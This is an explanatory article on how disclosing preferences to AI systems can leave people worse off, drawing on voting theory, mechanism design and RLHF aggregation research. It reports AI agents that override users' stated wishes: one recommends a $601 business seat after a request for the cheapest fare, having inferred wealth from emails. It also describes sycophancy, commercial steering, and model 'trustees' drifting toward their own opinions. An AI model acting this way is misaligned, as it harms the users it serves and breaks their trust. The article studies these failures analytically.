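# When telling an AI system your preferences leaves you worse off

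## What it means for disclosure to leave you worse off

AI assistants serve people better when they have information about them. A chatbot can suggest safer recipes to someone who has mentioned a nut allergy. An AI agent runs on the same kind of language model but also carries out tasks with tools such as email, search and payment. It can use much more information, such as the user's income, employer, health and past purchases. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that this broad access makes an agent more useful but also lets it infer facts the user never mentioned, such as financial distress.

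People presumably benefit most of the time from telling an AI system their preferences, but sometimes they get a worse result than if they had kept quiet. Economists and voting theorists studied such losses long before AI assistants existed, and researchers have now begun to test the assistants themselves.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from tests with simulated users, in which a user asks an agent for the most affordable fare to Chicago. With no information about the user, the agent recommends a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's data, it finds three emails about money, infers that the user would pay more, and recommends a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket is still available. Nobody had told the agent the user's net worth or instructed it to consider wealth.

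Disclosure means giving a system information about one's preferences, values or circumstances, either by stating it or by letting the system read or infer it. Letting an agent read an inbox counts, even if the user never mentions money. The silent baseline is the outcome the same person would have had from the same system without the disclosure, here the $91 ticket. A no-show failure occurs when a person ends up worse off, by their own preferences, than at the silent baseline.

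The baseline is using the same AI system without disclosing your preferences, rather than using no AI at all. If an agent pushes overpriced seats on everybody, a user who keeps quiet overpays too, so disclosure causes no extra loss. A system that isn't told your preferences still has the request itself and whatever default it applies to a typical customer.

### The election behind the name

The name comes from voting theory. In an instant-runoff election, voters rank the candidates. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next name on it. This repeats until someone has a majority.

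Suppose fifteen voters rank three candidates. Six rank them A, B, C; five rank them B, A, C; and four rank them C, B, A. Two more voters then arrive, both with the ranking C, B, A.

| | First choices for A | For B | For C | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 voters | 6 | 5 | 4 | C | B beats A, 9 to 6 |
| 17 voters | 6 | 5 | 6 | B | A beats C, 11 to 6 |

The two newcomers ranked A last, but their votes caused A to win. Their ballots eliminated B instead of C, and A then beat C. If they had not voted, B, their second choice, would have beaten A.

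*The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences* (Mohsin, 2026) credits Fishburn and Brams with the first study of the paradox and defines it generally. Let $f$ be a rule that picks a winner from a set of ballots $P$, and let $f(P) = a$. The paradox occurs if every voter in some group $G$ prefers another candidate $b$ to $a$, and $b$ would win if $G$ did not vote, so $f(P - G) = b$. It never occurs under plurality, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, or under the Borda count, which awards points by ballot position.

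Disclosing their preferences left some voters worse off in Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives. Nick Begich was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola then beat Sarah Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) found that 6,000 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last would have done better not to vote. Without their ballots, Palin would have been eliminated instead of Begich, and by the same ballot counts Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451.

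Graham-Squire and McCune call this the first documented case in an American ranked-choice election, and earlier work also suggested that such cases are rare. Mohsin's simulations suggest they may be more common. He placed five candidates at random on a left–right line and looked for one form of the paradox, in which voters at one end gain by abstaining. The conditions for this form arose in about 5.2% of 100,000 trials, and the paradox followed in about 19% of those, or about 1% of all trials. The paradox can also arise in other ways, and the risk grows with the number of candidates.

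The two newcomers lost because of how the counting rule combined their honest ballots with everyone else's, so a no-show failure can happen without ill will.

### Taking part and telling the truth

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, elections and similar procedures. Its participation constraint requires that taking part leave a person at least as well off as staying out. How strict this requirement is depends on what the person knows when deciding whether to take part. Write $t$ for the person's own preferences, $s$ for everybody else's, $u$ for how well the person does by taking part and $u_0$ for how well they do by staying out.

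- Before people know their own preferences (the *ex ante* form), taking part must pay on average over everything: $E[u] \ge E[u_0]$.
- When people know only their own preferences (*interim*), it must pay on average for each kind of person: $E[u \mid t] \ge E[u_0 \mid t]$ for every $t$.
- When people know everyone's preferences (*ex post*), it must pay in every single case: $u(t,s) \ge u_0(t,s)$ for every $t$ and $s$.

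Each form implies the one before it. *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents* (2021) explains the two stronger forms by when a bidder may leave. Under the interim form, bidders must decide whether to take part before the auction starts, while under the ex post form they may still leave at the end.

Instant runoff violates the ex post form, as the seventeen-voter example shows. It may still satisfy the interim form, because a voter who ranks the candidates C, B, A and knows nothing about the other ballots can reasonably expect voting to help more often than it backfires.

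The other two forms give different results in the flight tests. Averaged over the models that Priyanshu and colleagues tested, access to personal data raised the recommended fare for wealthy users by $85 above the silent baseline and lowered it for low-income users by $51. Suppose people care only about price. Those who know they are wealthy should then refuse access to their inboxes, so the interim form fails. Those who do not yet know which group they will belong to should grant access only if they put the chance of being poor above 85/136, or about 63%. An average over all users can therefore look acceptable even when an identifiable group loses and its members can know this in advance.

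The same question of timing arises when economists judge whole procedures. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) distinguish six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure people's welfare and whether they allow for people's incentives to lie. They give an example of a rule that is efficient when those incentives are allowed for, but that everyone concerned might still reject.

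Misreporting your preferences is different from not participating. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. In elections, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) defines this to mean that no voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking while all other ballots stay the same. IEEE's reference page *Mechanism design* also distinguishes truthful reporting from the condition that participating leaves everyone at least as well off as abstaining.

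Plurality voting satisfies the participation constraint but is not strategyproof. If the original fifteen voters hold a plurality election, A wins with six votes. A still wins if the four C supporters stay at home, so they gain nothing by abstaining. But if they all lie and name B as their first choice, B wins 9 to 6, which they prefer. Grossi describes a vote in the Roman senate in which 100 senators likewise abandoned their favourite option to stop the one they liked least.

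Disclosing your preferences can also leave you worse off even when you couldn't gain by lying about them. Suppose a shopping service ignores the answers to its questionnaire but adds $20 to the bill of anyone who fills it in. Customers do no better by answering falsely, but they would save $20 by not answering at all.

The participation constraint concerns whether a user should connect their inbox to an AI assistant at all, while strategyproofness concerns whether they should give their true budget when the assistant asks for it. The two conditions become one only when a blank answer counts as a permitted report. Impossibility theorems on voting limit how far any rule can satisfy such conditions together.

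### Why information can hurt when someone else acts on it

A person who decides alone, with sound probabilities and no mistakes of reasoning, cannot expect to lose by learning something for free. The reason is that the person can always ignore the news and do what they would have done anyway, so the best plan with the information is at least as good as the best plan without it. In symbols, for actions $a$ and a piece of news $s$:

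$$E_s\left[\max_a E[u(a) \mid s]\right] \ge \max_a E[u(a)]$$

Suppose rain has a 30% chance, carrying an umbrella loses you 2 points and getting soaked loses you 10. With no forecast, you lose 3 points on average by leaving the umbrella at home and 2 by carrying it, so the sensible choice is to carry it every day. A perfect forecast cuts the average loss to 0.6, because you carry the umbrella only on wet days. A worthless forecast leaves it at 2. The guarantee that a forecast won't leave you worse off holds only on average. A forecast that is right nine times in ten will occasionally leave somebody soaked who would otherwise have stayed dry, through bad luck rather than a fault in the information.

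The result depends on the same party holding the information, choosing the action and bearing the consequences. Suppose a company runs a booking assistant that earns a 10% commission and can show a customer either a $91 ticket or a $601 one. Nearly everyone would buy the $91 ticket, but only one customer in ten would buy the $601 ticket, and the rest would buy nothing. If a customer has disclosed nothing, the company can expect to earn about $9.10 by showing the cheaper ticket and about $6 by showing the more expensive one, so the assistant shows the cheaper one. Now suppose the customer connects an inbox full of portfolio statements, and half of the people with such inboxes would buy the $601 ticket. The expected commission from showing that ticket rises to about $30, so the assistant shows it instead. A customer who buys it pays $510 more than they would have paid without connecting the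 inbox.

The inequality still holds in this story, but for the company. The extra information raised the average result of the party that chose the action, and the customer was not that party. (Where a seller changes the price itself to suit the buyer, and not the selection on display, economists call it price discrimination.)

The guarantee would carry over to the customer if the assistant had exactly the customer's aim and reasoned without error. The agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested earned no commission, so the $601 case more likely came from faulty inference: the agent treated evidence that the user *could* pay more as a reason to recommend something more expensive, even though the user had plainly asked for the lowest fare. A conflict of interest makes no-show failures easier to produce, but they can also occur without one.

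### Persuasion, sycophancy and commercial steering

Information about a user can turn into a loss by three main routes.

Persuasion works through the user's own judgement. A system that knows someone's values can pick the argument most likely to move them, such as thrift for one person and family safety for another. This is harmless or even welcome when the conclusion is good for the person, as with advice to see a doctor. It is harmful when the conclusion serves somebody else, and the harm can be serious because the system may change what the person wants, which is called a preference shift.

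Sycophancy is when an AI system agrees with or praises a user it should correct or question. Disclosing a preference gives the system an opinion to agree with. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound may get a fair assessment, but may get encouragement instead if they first mention that they quit their job to pursue it. This leaves the user worse off even if no third party profits, because they might have received an accurate answer if they hadn't mentioned quitting.

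Commercial steering means changing the options or advice a person gets to suit whoever earns from the sale. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026. It recommends products using a user's full shopping history, preferences and audio data, but users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's own goods, profit margins and advertising partners against the alternatives. Genasci Smith and colleagues base their argument on incentives and secrecy, and do not measure what any shopper has lost.

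All three can also happen to someone who discloses nothing. A flattering model also flatters users it knows nothing about, and the option a sponsor favours can be ranked first for every user.

### The comparison a study needs

To show that disclosure caused a loss, a study has to run the same system for the same person with and without disclosure and keep everything else the same. Simulated users make this easy. Priyanshu and colleagues built 32 of them, all named Alex, to cover every combination of five binary attributes, such as wealthy or financially troubled. Every user made the same request, and every agent chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. In the no-disclosure baseline, the agent saw only the request and the options.

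Without a baseline, we couldn't tell from the $136 gap in recommended fares between wealthy and low-income users whether disclosure raised the fare for wealthy users, lowered it for low-income users, or did both. Even a rise above the baseline is little evidence of harm by itself, since a wealthy traveller who makes an open request may be glad to get a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap has no clear meaning for welfare, so they added requests for the cheapest option, where a more expensive recommendation plainly goes against the user.

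Real people are harder to study, because the same person can't meet an assistant for the first time twice, once disclosing and once staying silent. Researchers can instead assign people at random to disclose or stay silent and compare the groups. Comparing people who *chose* to disclose with people who did not is much weaker, because the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as how much they trust the assistant. Even random assignment yields only an average effect, which can be zero even if disclosure leaves many people worse off, as when half the participants gain $50 and half lose $50.

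If an assistant is sponsored, a study also has to compare it with a neutral one. Suppose the sponsored assistant costs users $20 more than the neutral one when they don't disclose their preferences, and $50 more when they do. Users who disclose would have lost $20 anyway, so disclosure added $30.

### Worse off by which standard

The flight case is easy to judge by stated wishes, because the user asked for the most affordable ticket and a $601 ticket is a bad answer to that request. People also use two other standards. The first is later endorsement, which is whether the person would approve of the result looking back and knowing what happened. The second is long-run interest, which is how the person's life actually goes, whatever they say about it at the time.

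Applying any of them takes care, even in elections, where voters write their preferences down. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) studies elections that fill several seats at once, where it can be unclear whether a group of voters would have been better off not voting. It searches only for unambiguous cases, such as one in which a candidate among the voters' top two loses a seat to someone they did not rank.

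The standards can also contradict one another, a conflict political theorists have long described using two kinds of representative, the delegate and the trustee. A delegate does what constituents say they want, while a trustee uses independent judgement about what is good for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's approach in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to language models in *From Delegates to Trustees*. They generated a hundred fictional American voters and had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, vote on policy proposals on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated how well the voter would fare under a yes vote and under a no vote, and chose the vote with the higher total.

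One version of the trustee method has the model score each option from 0 to 100 in six successive five-year periods and adds up the scores with a discount factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Changing $\alpha$, the weight on the future, can reverse the trustee's vote even when the voter and the predictions stay the same. Suppose a policy would score 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the other five, while rejecting it would score 60 in the first period and 50 in each of the others. With $\alpha = 1$, the totals are 340 for accepting and 310 for rejecting, so the trustee votes yes. With $\alpha = 0.3$, they are about 66 and 81, so it votes no.

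On questions where experts largely agree, the long-run trustee moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% of the fictional voters under delegates to nearly 100% under the trustee. On contested questions, the trustee moved towards the model's default opinion. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%, and the share of votes cast for Republican profiles that matched the model's default on contested policies rose from 19% to nearly 62%. Fictional voters can't be asked whether they approve, but the result is a reason to be cautious about any assistant or study that relies on a model's estimate of a person's long-run interest, since that estimate may be largely the model's own opinion.

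Granting a person's stated wishes can work against their interests. Fulay and colleagues link the delegate role to sycophancy, in which a model gives too much weight to what the user wants now, such as affirmation, and too little to the user's interest in being right. A person who asks for praise and gets it has what they asked for, but may still be mistaken about their work.

Asking whether the user later endorses the outcome looks like a compromise between the two. This often works for a purchase, because the buyer can compare the fare they paid with the one they missed. It works less well for persuasion, because people tend to approve of the change after a system has changed their minds. Timing matters most with flattery, since a user may rate the conversation highly that evening but think differently a year later, when the business they discussed has failed.

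## Theoretical results on contributing preferences to a shared AI system

Companies that build chatbots show people pairs of answers, ask which one is better, and train a single model on everyone's replies. Each rating discloses a preference, and the silent baseline is the model the company would have trained without that person's ratings. As with instant-runoff voting, a rater can end up worse off than at this baseline even if the company only wants to serve its raters well.

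### Results from voting theory

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Instant runoff doesn't always elect it. In the seventeen-voter example, B beats both A and C by 11 votes to 6, yet A wins. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one doesn't remove the paradox. With at least four options and at least 25 voters, every rule that does this will, for some set of ballots, leave somebody worse off for having voted. Moulin also showed that with three options, one such rule, maximin, never leaves a voter worse off for having voted, provided it breaks ties in a fixed order. Maximin picks the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad.

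Moulin left open how many voters the conflict requires. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) showed that with four options, the conflict is unavoidable for 12 or more voters, and they constructed a rule that avoids it for 11 or fewer. They expressed the question of whether such a rule exists as a very large logic puzzle and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that either finds a solution or proves that none exists. They then converted the computer's proof into one that people can check by hand.

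A simpler result from the same paper, limited to the maximin rule, shows how the argument works. Brandt and his co-authors start with six ballots ranking the options a, b, c and d. If the rule elects a or b from these ballots, adding a seventh voter who ranks them a, b, c, d makes c win. If it elects c or d, adding a seventh voter who ranks them d, c, b, a makes b win. In either case, the seventh voter gets a worse outcome by voting than by abstaining.

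Chatbot training easily exceeds 12 raters and four possible answers. But Moulin's theorem applies only to rules that pick one winner without randomness, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) showed that a randomized rule can avoid the problem. A maximal lottery assigns each option a probability so that no rival has a majority advantage over the resulting draw. It always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and no group can make all its members better off by abstaining. A member counts as better off only if abstaining makes a good option at least as likely wherever the member draws the line between good and bad options, and more likely for at least one such line.

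Incentives to lie are harder to rule out than incentives to abstain. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from voters' rankings, and at least three options can win, then either the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking. The theorem assumes that voters may hold any ranking.

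The Borda count illustrates the second defect. Suppose three people rank four answers, and each ranking gives three points to the first answer, two to the second and one to the third. Two people rank them Y, X, Z, W and the third ranks them X, Y, Z, W, so Y wins with 8 points to X's 7. If the third person falsely puts Y last, Y falls to 6 points and X wins. Abstaining would not have helped this person, because Y would still have won by 6 to 4.

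### How RLHF combines people's judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works in three steps. People first compare pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward function, which gives every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$, so that the scores predict the choices as well as possible. The usual formula for the predicted chance that a rater picks $y$ over $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma(r(y) - r(y')), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{e^a}{1+e^a}$$

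The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the choice. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 0.5 means about 62%, and 2 means about 88%. In the last step, the developer trains the language model to give answers with high scores, often with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The fit usually pools all the ratings without regard to who gave them, which amounts to a voting rule. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count, so RLHF without the penalty selects the Borda winner. The Borda count is immune to the no-show paradox, but raters who understand the rule can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. For this reason, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the collection of feedback as a problem of mechanism design.

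This correspondence is only approximate in real training. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that it can fail if the developer shows raters some kinds of answers, such as long or controversial ones, more often than others, or if different groups of raters judge different pairs. It also fails if the formula above describes people's choices poorly.

### How honest support can backfire

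The Borda result describes a model that always gives the top-scoring answer, but a model that varies its answers can behave differently. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) study a model that chooses between two answers with the probabilities the fitted scores imply. If people ask it the same mix of questions that the raters judged, its average effect is the same as that of picking a rater at random for each question and copying a choice that rater would make.

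This leads to a no-show failure, as an example constructed here from their model shows. Suppose one other rater favours answer X over answer Y with log-odds 2, and so picks X 88% of the time. You also favour X, but only with log-odds 0.5, and pick it 62% of the time. A model fitted to the other rater's choices alone gives X 88% of the time. A model fitted equally to both of you gives it about 75% of the time:

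$$\frac{0.88 + 0.62}{2} \approx 0.75$$

You honestly reported that you prefer X, but the model now gives X less often. This is because you picked Y in 38% of your comparisons, far more often than the other rater did, and the fit counts those choices at full weight. The other rater is also worse off, even though you both prefer X.

You could avoid the loss by exaggerating. If you picked X every time, the model would give it 94% of the time. Wojtowicz and his co-authors prove more generally that, in their model, each rater does better by exaggerating their preference as long as raters choose with some randomness, and that exaggerating more is always better.

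The failure vanishes if the model always gives the favoured answer. The fitted log-odds for X are 2 without you and about 1.1 with you. Both are above zero, so the model gives X every time. This always holds for a single pair of answers, because adding another number above 50% to an average that is already above 50% can't bring it below 50%. Real training presumably falls somewhere between this case and the previous one, depending on how strongly it pushes the model towards the top-scoring answer.

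### Adding preferences instead of averaging them

To compare ways of combining preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues describe each answer by a list of features, such as how detailed or how friendly it is. Each person $n$ has a list of weights $\theta_n$, one for each feature, and values an answer by the weighted sum. For a question $z$ with two possible answers, let $\alpha_z$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. The person then prefers the first answer if $\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n$ is positive. The model has a list of weights $\theta$ of its own, and its impact vector is

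$$\psi(\theta) = E_z\left[\alpha_z\left(\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \theta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

The impact vector, $\psi(\theta)$, measures how much more of each feature the model delivers on average than a coin toss between the two answers would. A person's welfare is their weights multiplied by these amounts and summed, $U_n = \theta_n \cdot \psi(\theta)$. In the two-rater example, suppose X has one more unit of a single feature than Y. Your participation then lowers the impact from 0.38 to 0.25, your welfare from 0.19 to 0.13, and the other rater's welfare from 0.76 to 0.50.

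The model assumes that people value answers by a weighted sum of features, but this still allows for complicated preferences. In a revised version of the paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the features can themselves be complicated functions of an answer. For example, someone who prefers medium-length answers to short or long ones can fit the model if the features include closeness to a medium length.

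In this linear model, you cannot lose if the developer adds your weighted preferences to everybody else's and doesn't average them. Let $S$ be the weighted sum of the other people's preferences and let $w > 0$ be the weight on yours. Without you, the log-odds that the model gives the first answer to question $z$ are $\alpha_z \cdot S$. With you, they are

$$\alpha_z \cdot (S + w\theta_n) = \alpha_z \cdot S + w(\alpha_z \cdot \theta_n)$$

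The added term is positive if you prefer the first answer and negative if you prefer the second, so the answer you prefer becomes more likely. This happens on every question on which you have a preference, so your welfare can't fall.

This argument fails under averaging because averaging also divides the other people's preferences by a larger number when you join. The table shows the chance of answer X under four procedures.

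| Procedure | Without you | With you |
|---|---|---|
| Fit one model to both raters' choices | 88% | 75% |
| Average the two preference strengths (2 and 0.5) | 88% | 78% |
| Add the two preference strengths | 88% | 92% |
| Always give the favoured answer | 100% | 100% |

Brandl and colleagues prove a similar result for every procedure that maximises total welfare, whether or not preferences are linear in any features. Suppose the procedure chooses $x$ if you take part and $x'$ if you don't. Write $u$ for your welfare and $O$ for the total welfare of everyone else. Each choice is the best one for the people who took part, so

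$$O(x) + u(x) \ge O(x') + u(x') \quad \text{and} \quad O(x') \ge O(x)$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $u(x) \ge u(x')$. You do at least as well by taking part.

Both arguments assume that people report their preferences honestly and that the strength of different people's preferences can be measured on a common scale. A person who claimed to care ten times as much as they do would get ten times the influence.

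### Voting by issues, random dictatorship and limits on harm

One way to remove the reward for exaggeration is to ignore the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and his co-authors call one such procedure voting by issues. It puts each question to a separate vote between its two answers. An extra vote for an answer must never make that answer less likely to win, and a unanimous choice must always win. The procedure is strategyproof because you control only your own vote on each question, an honest vote can only help the answer you prefer, and you can't vote more strongly.

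Random dictatorship is a special case. The developer draws one rater at random, with fixed probabilities, and answers as that rater would prefer. Wojtowicz and his co-authors prove that a single model whose answers vary at random can have the same average impact, exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater. Ordinary RLHF approaches this procedure if every rater always picks the answer they prefer and the same raters judge every kind of question. In the two-rater example, the model would then always give X.

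A random dictatorship with equal chances also satisfies the participation constraint. If your joining brings a group to $N$ people, you get your own favourite answers with probability $1/N$. Otherwise the developer draws from the same people as before, so joining can't leave you worse off on average.

The procedure disadvantages people with strong minority preferences. If nine people slightly prefer one answer and the tenth would suffer badly from it, the model still gives that answer nine times in ten. In the worst case, the procedure achieves almost none of the possible total welfare.

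A developer can instead maximise total welfare subject to a floor $b_n$ for each person, so that $\theta_n \cdot \psi \ge b_n$. The solution is a weighted sum of preferences, with extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below their floors. A floor of zero guarantees that nobody does worse than they would with coin tosses. This is weaker than the participation constraint. In the two-rater example, your welfare of 0.13 is above zero but below the 0.19 you would have had by staying silent. To rule out no-show failures, a developer would have to set each person's floor at the welfare they would get from a model trained without their preferences.

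Wojtowicz and his co-authors calculated what these procedures would deliver for real people, using four sets of recorded choices:

- which patients should receive kidneys, with about 400 comparisons per person;
- where a charity should send donated food, with 19 people involved in the programme making 45 comparisons each;
- whom a vehicle should spare in the trolley problems of the Moral Machine project;
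- which chatbot answers are better, from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset.

They estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices and computed the impact vectors, without training a new chatbot. In the chatbot data, some people did worse than they would have with coin tosses under RLHF, under random dictatorship and even under the procedure that maximises total welfare. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, mostly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. Random dictatorship produced less welfare than was achievable in all four datasets, but none of them had the extreme conflict that leads to the worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which features were good and differed in how much they cared about them.

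These calculations show that a shared model can serve some people badly, but that isn't the same as a no-show failure, because someone who does worse than they would with coin tosses might do even worse if the developer left out their ratings.

### The cost of making RLHF strategyproof

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), raters care only about how the final model behaves, and they can answer comparisons as though they had different preferences. They can gain by doing this under two existing training methods, one of which maximises total welfare. Suppose answer A offers half a unit each of detail and friendliness, while answer B offers three-quarters of a unit of detail and no friendliness. One rater values only detail and the other only friendliness. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first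 rater pretends to dislike friendliness, the apparent total for A falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises that rater's true welfare from 0.5 to 0.75.

Preventing all such lies can be very costly. With $k$ raters, and average welfare scaled so that the best possible model achieves 1, any strategyproof method has a worst-case loss of at least

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With ten raters, the model achieves only a tenth of the possible welfare. More data doesn't help, because the bound holds even if the developer knows each rater's reported preferences exactly.

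The proof treats training as an election. Each answer is a candidate and each rater is a voter, who gets a welfare of 1 from their first choice, almost 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either have a dictator or limit the outcome to two candidates. If it has a dictator, suppose everyone else ranks the dictator's first choice last and the dictator's second choice first. The rule picks the dictator's first choice, although the second would have given all $k$ raters a welfare of 1 or almost 1. A rule limited to two candidates does badly when no rater ranks either of them first or second.

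Randomness doesn't avoid the bound. Suppose each of ten people has a different favourite answer, but all ten like an eleventh answer almost as much. A random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and uses their favourite, never chooses the eleventh answer, even though it would satisfy everybody.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by adding an assumption and accepting a small reward for lying. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

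1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, using maximum likelihood (the MLE of the name).
2. Work out a range of weights that could plausibly have produced those comparisons.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and do this for every plausible combination of weights.
4. Score each possible model by the worst of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

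Using the median limits what you can gain by lying. If you want more detail but the median rater wants less, exaggerating how much you want doesn't move the median, because you were already on that side of it. Claiming to want less can only work against you. Abstaining wouldn't help either, at least if the algorithm had everyone's exact weights, because adding a rater who wants more detail can't turn a median in favour of detail into one against it.

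The added assumption is that the developer can set each feature independently of the others. This is a strong condition, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. Under this assumption, with $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover the whole range of behaviour the model might adopt, because a lie could push the model anywhere in that range. The loss of welfare approaches zero as the number of raters grows, provided each makes enough comparisons.

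### A weaker guarantee against manipulation

Kim and colleagues limit how much a group can gain by lying about its preferences, but they don't try to remove the incentive to lie. They start from the problem that RLHF without a penalty reacts too sharply to small differences. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the model always gives the first, and a small shift in the ratings makes it always give the second. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that implements maximal lotteries, has the same problem when there are only two answers.

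Under their method, population-proportional alignment, an answer's probability depends on how many people might have it as their favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal this number exactly, but they do set a ceiling. If 30% of people prefer answer $i$ to some rival, no more than 30% can have $i$ as their favourite. The method finds the lowest such ceiling $u_i$ for each answer and sets the probabilities in proportion:

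$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

A group that makes up a share $w$ of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above $(w+1)/2$ by misreporting its preferences. A group of 20% can reach at most 60%, whereas RLHF and Nash learning have no such limit below 100%. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual limit is often lower. It covers only what a group can gain by lying, so it doesn't guarantee that a group does better by participating honestly than by abstaining.

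Kim and his co-authors tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group strategically misreported its preferences, its favourite film's probability of being recommended rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under a version of their method that somewhat favours popular films, the gain was less than 0.1 points. But people preferred the purely proportional version's recommendation to a randomly chosen film only about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF.

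They also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on simulated people's favourite colours. The proportional version represented minority favourites better than a standard method, but people preferred its answers to the original model's 62% of the time, compared with 86% for the standard method. They did not test manipulation in this experiment.

### Evidence from deployed training

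No one appears to have documented a deployed model that served people worse because they gave it honest feedback. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that even deliberate misreporting isn't a major issue for current chatbots, though they expect it to become one as AI systems make more consequential decisions. *Aggregation* lists strategic rating among the risks of RLHF but gives no real example.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen, because they would be hard to notice. A developer would have to train the model twice, once with a person's ratings and once without. Among thousands of raters, one person's ratings would probably change the model too little to measure. The test would be more practical for a large group, such as all the raters from one country.

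## Theoretical results on revealing preferences to a system with its own aims

In chatbot training, a rater can end up worse off because the developer combines their preferences with everyone else's. This problem doesn't arise when a person tells their own assistant what they want. Whether telling the assistant benefits the user then depends mostly on how much its aim differs from theirs. Theorists have analyzed cases ranging from full agreement to outright conflict.

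### An assistant that shares the user's aim

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot in which the person's preferences determine both players' scores, but only the person knows those preferences. The robot starts with probabilities over what the preferences might be and updates them as it watches the person act. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's aims from their behaviour, and the game is cooperative because the person can also act in order to teach the robot.

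In one example, the person and the robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A robot that has learned nothing makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is. If $\theta$ is 0.9 and the person makes two paperclips, the robot makes 90 more, which are worth 81.

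A further calculation from these numbers shows that a shared aim doesn't remove every risk. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Left to themselves, they would make two staples. A robot that takes this choice at face value concludes only that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. Had the robot seen nothing, its output would have been worth 50. This no-show failure occurs without any conflict of interest, because making two staples doesn't reveal how weak the person's preference is.

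The person can avoid it by making one of each, which earns them 0.02 less on their own turn but keeps the robot's output at 50. In the best solution, everyone with $\theta$ between about 0.45 and 0.55 does this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to act in ways that teach the system, even when doing so gives them a somewhat worse immediate result. In their simulations of a robot on a grid, the robot estimated the person's preferences more accurately from demonstrations chosen to teach than from demonstrations that headed straight for the best square.

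When the user and such an assistant coordinate well, giving the assistant information can't leave the user worse off on average, because the pair could always carry on as if the assistant had learned nothing. This is the umbrella argument applied to two parties acting as one. It requires the assistant's score to be exactly the user's, and both to start from the same probabilities. The paper treats AI misalignment as purely a matter of what the system doesn't know about the user, which leaves out an assistant that knows exactly what the user wants and earns more by recommending something else.

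### Partly shared aims

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of communication under a mild conflict of interest. One party knows something the other doesn't and sends a message, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. Messages are free and nobody can check them, which economists call cheap talk.

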